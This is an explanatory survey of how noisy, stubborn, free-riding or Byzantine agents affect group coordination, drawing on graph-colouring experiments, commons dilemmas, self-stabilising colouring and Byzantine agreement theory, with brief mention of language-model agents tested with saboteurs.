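# How a few noisy or uncooperative agents affect coordination in large groups

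## Coordination problems and the ways an agent can fail in them

Coordination means fitting together the choices of separate agents, which can be people, companies or computer programs. Many group tasks succeed only with coordination, although each agent sees only a small part of the whole. For example, neighbouring radio stations need different frequencies, computers that hold copies of one ledger need to agree on its latest entry, and boats that share a fishing ground need to leave enough fish to breed. Economists, computer scientists and sociologists all study how much harm a few members can do to such groups by choosing at random, refusing to adjust, benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, or sabotaging the task.

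In experiments, a few noisy or uncooperative agents have both helped and hindered group coordination. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, found that groups of people solved a colouring puzzle faster when three well-connected positions went to bots, simple programs that chose at random a tenth of the time. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) to settle on one number, and found that they agreed less often when a few saboteurs were present. These results can both be right, because making occasional random choices in a puzzle where groups get stuck is very different from deliberately obstructing a vote. Whether a few agents can derail a group depends on the problem the group faces, what the agents do, and what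 counts as derailing it.

### Two kinds of problem

In a pure coordination problem, all the agents want the same outcome, but none of them can see the whole problem. The standard example is graph colouring. A graph, or network, is a set of nodes joined by links, and the task is to colour each node so that no two linked nodes share a colour. A link whose two ends match is called a conflict. Frequency planning is one application, in which the nodes are transmitters, links join those close enough to interfere, and the colours are the available channels. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) describes another, in which lecturers book rooms, events that overlap in time need different rooms, and people keep negotiating swaps long after the sign-up sheet is full.

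Fewer colours make the task harder. If there is at least one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any node has, an agent can always find a free colour by checking its neighbours. With fewer colours, a free one is not guaranteed. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) puts the threshold at three colours, where agents can no longer rely on local choices and have to coordinate across the whole network. The experiments with people used the fewest colours that made a solution possible.

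Coordination can fail in a network of only six agents, such as the one that *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) calls a bowtie. Two central agents, A and B, share a link, and each has two outer neighbours with no other links. Each agent chooses whichever of two colours leaves it with the fewest conflicts, where a conflict is a link between agents of the same colour. Suppose A and B are both red and the four outer agents are all blue. If A turns blue, it clears its conflict with B but creates two new ones with its outer neighbours, so A stays red, and B stays red for the same reason. The outer agents have no conflicts, so they don't change either. This is gridlock, a state with conflicts left in which no single agent can reduce them by changing its own choice. The network would have no conflicts if A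 and the two outer neighbours of B were red and the other three agents were blue, but whichever agent changed first would have more conflicts than before.

Agreement on a single value is also a pure coordination problem. On any network that two colours can solve, it is equivalent to colouring, as *The dual problems of coordination and anti-coordination on random bipartite graphs* (2021) notes. In the bowtie, swapping the names "red" and "blue" for B and for A's outer neighbours turns the task of differing from one's neighbours into one of matching them. The gridlock then becomes two camps of three, one red and one blue, in which every agent already agrees with most of its neighbours. Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, prove that in a connected network of three or more agents, any colour that survives in this kind of gridlock is held by at least three of them.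 They also prove that no such gridlock exists when everyone is linked to everyone else. A single agent can therefore hold up agreement on its own only by breaking the rule.

Social dilemmas are different because each agent gains by doing what harms the group. In a public goods game, the players pay into a pot, the organiser multiplies the contributions and shares them out equally, and each player does better by paying nothing. The other main form is the common-pool resource, a stock such as a fishery that regrows but can run out if its users together take too much.

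The best-known account of that danger is the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968, crediting the idea to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin's *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons* describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore adds animals, and the pasture fails. Hardin treated ruin as inevitable wherever access is free. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* gives the main reply, that many communities with regulated access have used a common resource for a long time without collapse. Elinor Ostrom, who documented such cases, received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Hardin's reasoning about the single herdsman is sound enough,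 but Ostrom's cases weaken the inference that ruin must follow, because real users often make rules and watch each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same division for AI systems. It uses "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The division matters because the two failures need different remedies. Showing everyone the whole network might free a gridlocked group with a shared goal, but a herdsman still gains by adding a cow even when he can see the whole pasture.

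### Four kinds of troublesome agent

This section places each kind of agent in the same two settings, the bowtie above and an imaginary lake. The lake's fish stock regrows by ten tonnes a month, and ten boats have each agreed to take one tonne a month.

A noisy agent follows the common rule most of the time but sometimes chooses at random. This can help in the gridlocked bowtie. If one of B's outer neighbours turns red by chance, B has two red neighbours and one blue, so B turns blue, the other outer neighbour turns red in response, and the puzzle is solved. People sometimes do this on purpose. Kearns and colleagues counted 181 occasions on which a player who had a conflict-free colour created a conflict anyway, and many players reported doing so to get the group unstuck. On the lake, a noisy boat occasionally takes a random haul. There is no gridlock for it to break, and the error is harder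 to undo than a colour change because the fish can't be put back.

A stubborn agent, which some papers call a zealot or a committed agent, keeps one choice whatever the others do. One stubborn agent cannot make the bowtie unsolvable, because the network has two solutions, identical except that the colours are swapped, and any fixed colour fits one of them. Two stubborn agents can make it unsolvable. If one of B's outer neighbours always picks red and the other always picks blue, B will always conflict with one of them. On the lake, the effect depends on the catch the stubborn boat has fixed on. A boat that always takes one tonne is cooperating until a bad breeding season, when the other nine cut back and it does not.

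Free riders benefit from others' contributions or restraint without giving their own. On the lake, this is the boat that takes two tonnes while the rest hold to one. The colouring puzzle can be pure coordination or something closer to a dilemma, depending on how players are paid. Somebody in a gridlocked bowtie has to accept extra conflicts for a moment before anyone can do better, and a free rider leaves that to the others. Kearns and colleagues ran one session in which all 38 players earned $5 when the whole network was coloured correctly, which gave nobody a reason to hold back. In another session, each player earned $5 for finishing with a colour that differed from those of all neighbours. The outer agents of the bowtie would then already be on course to earn their $5, and moving would put it at risk.

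A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including deliberate sabotage. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack. In the bowtie, a Byzantine outer neighbour of B can copy B's colour every time B changes it, so the network never reaches a full solution. On the lake, a Byzantine crew might catch fish it cannot sell, or report false catches so that the other crews misjudge the stock.

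Taken literally, that last definition includes the other three. Computer scientists long sorted machines only into correct and faulty ones. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that this is too coarse for services that many separate owners run together, such as a scheme in which students in a dormitory store backups on each other's computers. Guarantees against Byzantine machines hold only while such machines stay below some fraction of the total. If every owner can save disk space by cheating, every machine may deviate, and no such limit is believable. The paper's model therefore has three classes: altruistic machines always follow the protocol, rational ones depart from it exactly when doing so benefits them, and Byzantine ones depart for any reason, whether a fault, a break-in or malice. Rational machines respond to penalties, while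 Byzantine ones may not. The line between these two classes is not exact, because Aiyer and colleagues count selfish machines that collude as Byzantine.

### What "derail" can mean

In the plainest sense, a group is derailed when it never reaches its goal. In agreement problems this is called a liveness failure, which means that the group reaches no decision, rather than a wrong one. Experiments have to end, so in practice "never" means "not within the time limit". Players in both colouring experiments had five minutes, Jones and colleagues gave their simulated agents 10,000 rounds of updates, and Berdoz and colleagues stopped after 50 rounds of messages. A group that would have finished one round later counts as a failure, so it is hard to tell a blocked group from a slow one. Slowness is itself a kind of derailment when pay falls with every second. Averages can also hide the difference.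 Kearns and colleagues counted unsolved games as lasting the full 300 seconds when they computed mean durations, so a network that nobody would ever have solved looks merely slow.

A group can also reach its goal and then lose it. A noisy agent that helped to solve the bowtie keeps choosing at random afterwards and will eventually undo the solution. Jones and colleagues counted a network as solved once it reached a colouring, so later lapses did not affect the score. Such lapses would be a problem in a radio network, which has to stay free of interference for years.

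Agents can also fail by coordinating on a worse outcome. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters choose separately between a stag and a rabbit. They catch the stag only if both go for it. A hunter who tries alone gets nothing, while a hunter who goes for the rabbit always eats. Both may therefore choose the rabbit, even though they would do better by hunting the stag together. Gächter notes that models in which players make occasional mistakes predict this result, so the benefits of noise in colouring games may not carry over to other games.

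Finally, total welfare can fall without any visible breakdown. The lake may support ten boats for decades while yielding half the catch it could have.

A study's conclusion can depend on whether it measures success by link, by player or for the whole group, especially when the goal is all or nothing. In a colouring task, linked players must choose different colours, and a single conflict anywhere counts as total failure. One of the networks that Kearns and colleagues used had 38 players and 73 links. With one conflict left, 72 links and 36 players are free of conflict. Under the individual payment scheme those 36 would each collect $5, but under the group scheme nobody would be paid. All-or-nothing goals also become harder to meet as the group grows. If every agent has an independent 1% chance of showing a wrong colour at a given moment, a group of 20 has no wrong colours about 82% of the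 time and a group of 500 less than 1% of the time, even though the average member is equally reliable in both.

Whether a group has failed also depends on which agents are counted. The Byzantine agent that copies B's colour permanently prevents a full solution, but the other five agents can still settle every link among themselves. The bowtie therefore fails by the standard of the colouring experiments, which require a full solution, but can succeed by that of Berdoz and colleagues, who ask only whether the honest agents agree with one another.

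### The same group without the troublemakers

Groups often fail to coordinate even without troublesome agents. Jones and colleagues checked every case in the bowtie and found that six agents who all follow the rule, starting from random colours and moving in random order, end in gridlock with probability 29/120, or about one time in four. People playing without bots failed in 10 of the 30 control sessions that Shirado and Christakis ran, and in 7 of the 38 games that Kearns and colleagues ran. Language models have done worse. In 600 runs with no saboteur, using two small Qwen3 models, Berdoz and colleagues saw valid agreement 41.6% of the time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even where classical theory guarantees that some method would succeed. When a group with a saboteur fails, the failure is therefore weak evidence that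 the saboteur caused it. The fair comparison is with the same group, on the same task, without the troublesome agents.

Groups with and without disruptive agents need to be otherwise the same for a fair comparison, which takes some care. Berdoz and colleagues found that the larger of their two models reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention Byzantine agents, and in 59.1% when they warned that some might be present, though none were. Since the warning alone lowered agreement, both groups in a comparison need the same wording. Group size also needs to match. The same team tested sabotage by adding one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, which made the group bigger. Valid agreement in their groups without saboteurs had fallen from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, so some of the harm could come from the increase in size. Shirado and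 Christakis avoided this by replacing people with bots. They also ran sessions with bots that made no random choices, which separates the effect of the noise from the effect of having bots at all.

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) defines the "Price of Malice" by comparing the welfare of a selfish group that contains Byzantine players, or saboteurs, with that of an entirely selfish group. The more familiar "Price of Anarchy" compares a selfish group with a perfectly cooperative one, and so measures the welfare lost to selfishness. Measuring sabotage against perfect cooperation would blame the saboteurs for those losses too. The paper's test case is a network whose members either pay for anti-virus software or risk infection through unprotected neighbours, while the Byzantine members only pretend to have paid. If the selfish members know that some members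 are Byzantine and prepare for the worst, they become more willing to protect themselves, and the group as a whole can end up better off than it would have been without any Byzantine members.

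## Theory: random and stubborn nodes in graph colouring

Graph colouring suits exact analysis because an agent's rules fit in a few lines and a small network has few enough states to check one by one. Jones and colleagues used it to determine when random choices free a stuck group and when they stop the group from settling. Research on fault-tolerant computing covers the harder cases, in which some nodes never adjust or sabotage the colouring.

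### How greedy agents get stuck

The networks that Jones and colleagues studied all have a solution with two colours. The agents start with random colours and then take turns in a random order, with one turn each per cycle. On its turn, a greedy agent goes through up to three steps:

1. If its colour matches none of its neighbours, it keeps that colour.
2. Otherwise, if the other colour would match none of them, it switches.
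3. Otherwise, it takes whichever colour leaves it with fewer conflicts, and picks at random if there is a tie.

A greedy turn never adds a conflict to the network, which is why the six-agent bowtie can lock with its central agents A and B in one colour and all four outer agents in the other.

Only two of the 64 possible starting colourings are already in gridlock, so it usually results from the agents' own moves. Suppose A and B both start red and the four outer agents move first. Each outer agent sensibly chooses blue to avoid its red neighbour, but together these choices lock A and B into red before either has had a turn. More generally, the outcome depends on the first turn of whichever central agent moves second, say B. If both of B's outer neighbours have the opposite colour to A at that moment, B does best by matching A, and the network locks. In every other case B takes the opposite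 colour to A, and each outer agent then settles on the opposite colour to its central neighbour.

The gridlock probability of 29/120 comes from all 46,080 combinations of starting colours and turn orders. Jones and colleagues found that every run had either locked or reached a solution after two cycles. Any link whose two ends each have at least three links can lock in the same way, so larger networks can contain many bowties.

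### How much randomness helps

Jones and colleagues then made some of the agents noisy. Each agent has a probability *r* of being noisy, and the rest stay greedy. In one version, a noisy agent may choose at random on any turn, before it checks its neighbours. In the other, it may do so only when it is in conflict and neither colour would clear all its conflicts. The probabilities that the bowtie stays in gridlock are approximately:

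- random choices at any time: (29/120)(1 − *r*)⁶
- random choices only when in conflict: (29/120)(1 − *r*)²

Each exponent is the number of agents that could break the gridlock. If noisy agents can choose at random at any time, one in any of the six positions is eventually enough, so gridlock lasts only if all six agents are greedy. If they can choose at random only during a conflict, A or B must break the gridlock, because the four outer agents have no conflicts. With *r* = 0.15, the share of bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, the bowtie stays locked about 9% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second, compared with 24% without noise. The formulas become less accurate when noisy agents choose at random very often, because they may then disturb the network before gridlock has formed.

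Checking every case is impossible for large networks, so the team simulated networks of 50 and 500 agents, with an average of two or 20 neighbours per agent, for up to 10,000 cycles.

When noisy agents could choose at random at any time, sparse networks, with two neighbours per agent on average, stayed in gridlock if there was too little randomness and nearly always had an agent showing the wrong colour if there was too much. Sparse networks of 50 agents did best when a large share of the agents were noisy but each rarely chose at random. No setting worked well for sparse networks of 500. In dense networks, with 20 neighbours per agent on average, randomness only made results worse, because agents already have enough information to make good greedy choices and one wrong colour creates conflicts with many neighbours at once.

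Even where noise helped in the end, it slowed the group down at first. Early in a run, none of the noisy rules reduced conflicts faster than the greedy rule. A test with a short time limit could therefore make useful noise look harmful.

Limiting random choices to agents in conflict improved the results when nearly all agents were noisy, but too much noise still worsened results in networks that were both large and dense. The most successful rule also required that none of the conflicted agent's neighbours had changed colour in the previous cycle. When nearly all agents followed this rule, they almost always found a solution, whatever the size or density of the network.

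This rule works well because agents choose randomly only when random choices are likely to be needed. In gridlock no agent changes colour, so a conflict with no recent changes around it suggests that greedy choices can no longer resolve it. While neighbours are still changing, the conflict may clear without a random choice, which could undo their progress. An agent with 20 neighbours will often have seen one of them change recently, so random choices stay rare until the network has nearly settled and stop once it has no conflicts.

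However, the rule is a poor choice when only a few agents can be noisy, because the agents best placed to break a gridlock may have no conflicts of their own, as in the bowtie. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that when noisy agents are few, they occasionally choose at random whether or not they have a conflict. They also warn that the bowtie analysis does not apply to three colours, where the structures that cause gridlock are larger and more complicated.

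Simulations suggest that noise can also help when there are four colours rather than two. In *The balance of autonomous and centralized control in scheduling problems*, Blunck, Armbruster and colleagues (2018) placed 60 agents in a ring and linked each to its three nearest neighbours on either side, so that any four agents in a row needed four different colours. One stretch of the ring might settle on repeating red, blue, green, yellow, while another settled on repeating red, green, blue, yellow. Neither stretch had conflicts within it, but conflicts arose where the two met. The last few conflicts could drift around the ring for a long time.

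The team then added four "leaders", which followed the same rule as the others but had links all over the ring. The leaders changed colour more often than the ring agents did, which broke up stretches of the ring whose colourings did not fit together. The team had expected the leaders to settle first and impose a colouring on the rest. Replacing the leaders with artificial sources of noise gave similar results. Performance began to fall once each ring agent had links to two or three leaders on average, unless the leaders also had links to one another. Several well-connected noisy agents can therefore interfere with one another if they don't coordinate.

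### Reaching a solution and keeping it

A simulation that stops at the first solution doesn't show how lasting noise disrupts the colouring afterwards. Suppose that every agent in a two-colour network chooses at random 10% of the time. Half of those choices are right by luck, so each agent picks a wrong colour on about 5% of its turns, even if all its other choices are right. The chance of a cycle with no wrong pick is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, for 50 agents, and 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about seven in a trillion, for 500 agents.

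A group of 50 would therefore have a clean cycle about once in 13 cycles, so it would easily count as successful within 10,000 cycles, though it would usually lose the solution in the next cycle. A group of 500 would have a clean cycle less than once in 100 billion cycles, which helps explain why no setting worked well in the large sparse networks.

Having fewer noisy agents helps a great deal. If 15% of the agents are noisy, a group of 50 has seven or eight of them, and about two thirds of its cycles pass without a wrong pick. A group of 500 has 75 noisy agents, and only about 2% of its cycles pass without a wrong pick. The larger group can still reach a solution at some point, but 2% is far too little for a system that has to stay free of conflicts.

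One remedy is to reduce the noise over time, as in simulated annealing, a search method that begins with many random moves and gradually makes fewer. Jones and colleagues point out that this normally needs a shared signal to tell every agent how far the search has got, and agents that know only their neighbours' colours have no such signal. Allowing random choices only during a conflict has a similar effect without a shared signal, because the noise disappears as the agents resolve their conflicts.

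Lasting noise matters less if the group can tolerate a few conflicts. In the example where everyone is noisy, a link is in conflict when exactly one of its two ends is wrong, which happens about 9.5% of the time. About 90% of links are therefore free of conflict at any moment, whether the network has 50 agents or 500.

Fitzpatrick and Meertens, in *An Experimental Assessment of a Stochastic, Anytime, Decentralized, Soft Colourer*, studied such an application, a network of small sensors that track moving targets. The colours stand for time slots, and a conflict means two tasks need the same sensor at once. Some tasks then fail, but the rest of the network keeps working. When they corrupted a small share of the messages in which nodes announced their new colours, the number of conflicts rose roughly in proportion. Heavier corruption did more damage, but the colouring never broke down altogether.

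### Stubborn and copying agents

Like the bowtie, every connected network that can be solved with two colours stays solvable with one stubborn agent. As *The dual problems of coordination and anti-coordination on random bipartite graphs* notes, each of these networks has exactly two solutions, and one of them always fits the stubborn agent's colour.

Two stubborn agents can make a full solution impossible if their fixed colours conflict. The two colours alternate along any path in a solved network, so agents an even number of links apart must match and agents an odd number apart must differ. When stubborn agents pick their fixed colours at random, two of them are compatible half the time and five of them only one time in 16.

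Greedy agents can fail to find a solution even when one exists. If A in the bowtie is stubborn and the other five agents are greedy, the failure rate across all starting colours and turn orders is 1/3, compared with 29/120 when all six are greedy. If one of the outer agents is stubborn instead, the rate rises to 15/32, or about 47%.

The outer agent does more harm, although it has only one link, because the others can easily settle on the solution that conflicts with its colour. Suppose B's stubborn neighbour is blue, and the other five agents have settled on the solution in which B is also blue. B has one conflict, but turning red would give it two, so it stays blue.

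Stubborn agents can also disrupt agents far away from them. If a long chain of greedy agents has a stubborn agent at each end, the fixed colours of those two can make at least one conflict along the chain unavoidable. A greedy agent involved in the conflict has the same colour as one neighbour and a different colour from the other, so switching would only change which neighbour it conflicts with. The greedy rule therefore makes it choose at random, and whenever it switches, the conflict moves one link along. The conflict can move back and forth along the chain forever.

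A Byzantine agent that keeps copying one neighbour's colour prevents a lasting solution, however many colours there are. When it copies B in the bowtie, the conflict stays local because B would clear one conflict by switching but create two with its other neighbours. If the copied node has only one other neighbour, either colour leaves it with one conflict, so it sometimes switches at random and can spread the conflict to the rest of the network.

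### Spare colours

Extra colours make a network much harder to block. If B has one outer neighbour that is stubbornly red and another that is stubbornly blue, a third colour lets it turn green. Three colours still fail if A is in the same position, because A and B would then both need green. A fourth colour solves this, because no agent in the bowtie has more than three neighbours, so at least one colour is always free.

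In practice, a network may need fewer colours than this guarantee requires. Fitzpatrick and Meertens tested grids of 1,000 to 5,000 nodes in which most nodes had eight neighbours. The grids needed at least four colours, and nine would have guaranteed each node a colour that none of its neighbours was using. With four colours, just under 1% of links were still in conflict after 10,000 steps. With five, about one link in 80,000 was. With seven, no conflicts remained after about 140 steps, and with eight, none remained after about 40.

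Those results depended on nodes keeping their colour once they had no conflicts. Under an earlier version of the rule, nodes kept switching between equally good colours, and having many spare colours left the network with more conflicts than having only four. Nodes in these simulations could change colour in the same step, so two neighbours sometimes picked the same free colour. The researchers limited such collisions by giving each node only a 30% chance of acting in any step. When they raised this to 90% under the earlier rule, the nodes kept changing colour and the result was worse than if they had all picked at random.

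Spare colours also have drawbacks. In the sensor network, each additional colour adds a time slot to the schedule, so each sensor waits longer for its turn. If the schedule gets too long, a target can cross a sensor's whole range before the sensor switches on. A radio planner is similarly limited by the number of channels available.

### How far a saboteur's influence can spread

Computer scientists who study self-stabilising systems have asked how far the effects of a Byzantine node spread. A self-stabilising system reaches a correct state from any starting state and stays there, so it recovers from any temporary fault. This guarantee assumes that faults eventually stop, but a Byzantine node can misbehave for ever. In *A Self-Stabilizing Link-Coloring Protocol Resilient to Unbounded Byzantine Faults in Arbitrary Networks*, Masuzawa and Tixeuil describe how the node's neighbours react to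 its changes and their own neighbours react in turn, which could keep the whole network from settling.

Nesterenko and Arora (2002), in *Tolerance to Unbounded Byzantine Faults*, introduced a stronger property called strict stabilisation and a measure called the containment radius. The containment radius is the greatest distance, in links, at which a Byzantine node can affect a correct one. Every correct node farther away must eventually reach a correct result and keep it. For graph colouring, they achieved a containment radius of one, so a Byzantine node can affect only its direct neighbours. This holds for any number of Byzantine nodes, but if they are spread widely enough, every correct node may be next to one.

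Spare colours can make such containment possible. Suppose each node always has a free colour available and neighbours never change colour at the same moment. A Byzantine node can keep its neighbour changing colour for ever by repeatedly copying it. But the neighbour always switches to a colour that no node around it is using, so it creates no conflict with the correct nodes beyond it, and they have no reason to change.

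Even with spare colours, a disturbance can spread if the rule makes nodes change more than they need to. *Analyzing the Fault-Containment Time of Self-Stabilizing Algorithms* (2014) compares how two colouring rules handle a milder problem, a single temporary fault in one node. Both rules allow one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any node has. Under one rule, the fault can cause colour changes as many links away as that largest number of neighbours. Under the other, only direct neighbours ever have to respond.

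Masuzawa and Tixeuil achieved even tighter containment for a related task, colouring the links so that no two links at the same node share a colour. This is harder in one respect, because two nodes must agree on each colour and one of them may be Byzantine. Their method uses 2Δ − 1 colours, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any node has. A link touches at most 2Δ − 2 others, so one colour is always free. Once two correct nodes have agreed on a colour for their link, they ignore later proposals that clash with it. Each node also gives its undecided neighbours priority in rotation, so a Byzantine neighbour can't push ahead of the others for ever. Every link between two correct nodes gets a permanent colour within 2Δ + 2 rounds, which is eight rounds if no node has more than three neighbours.

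How closely damage can be contained depends on the task. Dubois, Masuzawa and Tixeuil (2010), in *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization*, explain that if a task rules out certain combinations of states at two distant nodes, the containment radius must be at least the distance between them. Their example is building a tree in which every node points towards a single root. A Byzantine node can pretend to be the root and mislead distant nodes, and no method can keep the damage from even one such node within a fixed distance in every network. For this task, they offer the weaker guarantee that a Byzantine node can disturb distant nodes only a limited number of times.

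Two-colouring has the same weakness, even though each node can check its own links. In a connected network, the colour of one node determines the colour of every other, so two stubborn agents at opposite ends of a chain can disturb everyone in between. The containment radius of one therefore depends on spare colours and doesn't apply to the two-colour networks that Jones and colleagues studied.

Nodes can cause problems without being malicious. Ghinea, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures*, studied nodes that stop working. When a node crashes, its last messages may reach only some of its neighbours, which leaves the surviving nodes with conflicting information about the network. Their colouring methods guarantee a correct result at every surviving node with no crashed neighbour.

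The number of extra rounds this protection requires depends on the problem. When each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, colouring with one spare colour takes a number of rounds that hardly grows with the size of the network. Ghinea and colleagues prove that this remains true however many nodes crash. They also construct a problem for which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the network's size when nothing fails, but in proportion to the size itself when nodes can crash. For a million nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 rounds compared with a million. The slow problem contains an agreement task in which distant nodes must all settle on one bit of information that starts at a single node.

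## Theory: reaching agreement when some members are faulty

Agents that must agree on one value have to match every other agent, however distant, whereas agents colouring a network only have to differ from their neighbours. A single faulty agent can therefore affect the whole group. How much harm it does depends on how the others combine the values they receive, and averaging, the simplest rule, gives them no protection against it.

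### Averaging with a stubborn agent

Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, are linked in a line, with Q in the middle. Each agent holds a number and, in every round, replaces it with the mean of its neighbours' values. But P is stubborn and stays at 100, while Q and R start at 0.

| Round | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
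| 4 | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The gap between P and the others halves every two rounds, so Q and R converge to 100 whatever values they start from.

The same happens on any connected network with one stubborn agent. Suppose all opinions have stopped changing. If the agent with the highest value isn't the stubborn one, its value is the mean of its neighbours' values, so they must all have that value too. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on until the stubborn agent is reached. The highest value is therefore the stubborn agent's, and by the same argument so is the lowest, so everyone holds that value. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that opinions do settle there, whatever the other agents' starting opinions. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) shows that one misbehaving agent can steer the network to any value it chooses by holding to that value.

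A group with two stubborn agents may never agree. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives a three-agent example in which two stubborn agents keep their different opinions forever and the third settles halfway between them.

### Why one liar in three is too many

A Byzantine agent, unlike a stubborn one, can tell different members different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many Byzantine agents a group can withstand. In their problem, each agent starts with a private value and exchanges one-to-one messages with the others. The honest agents must all end up with the same list of everyone's values. The list must give each honest agent's true value, though it can give any value for a Byzantine agent. The honest agents can then reach the same decision by applying any shared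 rule to the list, such as taking the majority.

In a group of N agents, of which B are Byzantine, agreement can be guaranteed only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Four agents can withstand one Byzantine agent, seven can withstand two and 100 can withstand 33. An honest majority is not enough, since six honest agents have no guarantee of agreement if the group also includes three Byzantine ones.

According to a later note on the paper's Microsoft page, people had generally assumed that three computers could cope with one faulty one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explain why they can't. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three is a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing as each other, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. Lieutenant 1 could be in either of these situations:

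- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and claims that his order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order.

Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both situations. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, and since he can't tell whether the commander is loyal, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The traitorous commander has therefore made one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Further discussion doesn't help, because a traitor can keep the messages consistent with both situations. Pease and colleagues proved that the task stays impossible even with unlimited rounds of messages.

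Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger armies by imagining that each of the three generals simulates a third of a larger group. If some method let 3B generals withstand B traitors, three generals could simulate it and withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

Adding a fourth agent makes agreement possible because the honest agents can outvote the liar. In Pease and colleagues' procedure, the agents first exchange their values and then tell each other what they heard. This gives each agent three reports of every other agent's value, one direct and two second-hand. The agent records the majority value, or an agreed default if all three differ. Suppose P, Q and R are honest, and S tells P and Q that its value is 1 but tells R that it is 2. After the second round, all three honest agents hold the reports 1, 1 and 2, so they all record 1 for S. If S instead lies to Q about P's value,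 Q still records the true value because P and R both report it correctly.

Accepting approximate agreement doesn't relax the requirement. Lamport and colleagues show that if two lieutenants could reliably agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could use the same method to agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Because their times would be within ten minutes of each other, one lieutenant would never attack while the other retreated.

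Signatures do relax this limit, because they stop a liar from misreporting what someone else said. If a commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can expose him by comparing the orders. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures nobody can forge, loyal lieutenants can act together however many traitors there are. Signatures ensure that everyone counts the same votes, but a Byzantine majority can still win the vote. So taking the majority of a shared list works only if fewer than half of the agents are faulty, as Fischer (1983) notes in *The Consensus Problem in Unreliable Distributed Systems*.

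### Missing links and extra rounds

The 3B + 1 result assumes that every agent can contact every other directly. For other networks, *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) adds the condition that connectivity must be greater than 2B. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. The bowtie has a connectivity of one, since removing either central agent splits it. It can't guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine agent, although its six agents would be enough if they were all in direct contact.

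Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, describes four agents in a ring, where X and Y can reach each other only through U and W. If U or W is Byzantine, it can alter whatever passes through it, so X and Y get conflicting accounts and can't tell which go-between to believe. Sending copies along 2B + 1 routes that share no go-betweens solves this, because Byzantine agents can corrupt at most B copies, leaving at least B + 1 true ones. Dolev proves that agreement is possible under the same two conditions even if the agents don't know the layout of the network. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method requires only a chain of honest agents between any two honest agents.

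Agreement also takes time. Fischer reports that any method that withstands B Byzantine agents needs at least B + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, with or without signatures. In the signed method, each agent that passes on an order adds its signature, so an order that arrives in round B + 1 carries B + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to an honest agent, who will have sent the order to everyone else. If the group stopped one round earlier, an honest agent could receive an order signed only by Byzantine agents and have no time to tell the others. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains that B + 1 rounds can be necessary even if the faulty agents only crash, but that methods that use random choices take a constant number of rounds on average.

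All these guarantees require everyone to know when a round is over. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, dropped that assumption and let messages take arbitrarily long. No method without random choices can then guarantee a decision, even if at most one agent might crash. The others can't tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow, and with unlucky timing they can stay undecided forever. Fischer's survey describes a method by Ben-Or that uses random choices to reach agreement with probability 1 despite these delays, as long as fewer than a fifth of the agents are Byzantine.

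### Trimming extreme values

In the original method of Pease and colleagues, agents pass on reports of reports, and message traffic grows exponentially with the number of Byzantine agents. Agents can communicate less if they keep averaging but ignore extreme values. With a trimming filter, each agent drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest, where *f* is the largest number of Byzantine agents it expects to face. Researchers call these filters the "mean-subsequence-reduced" family.

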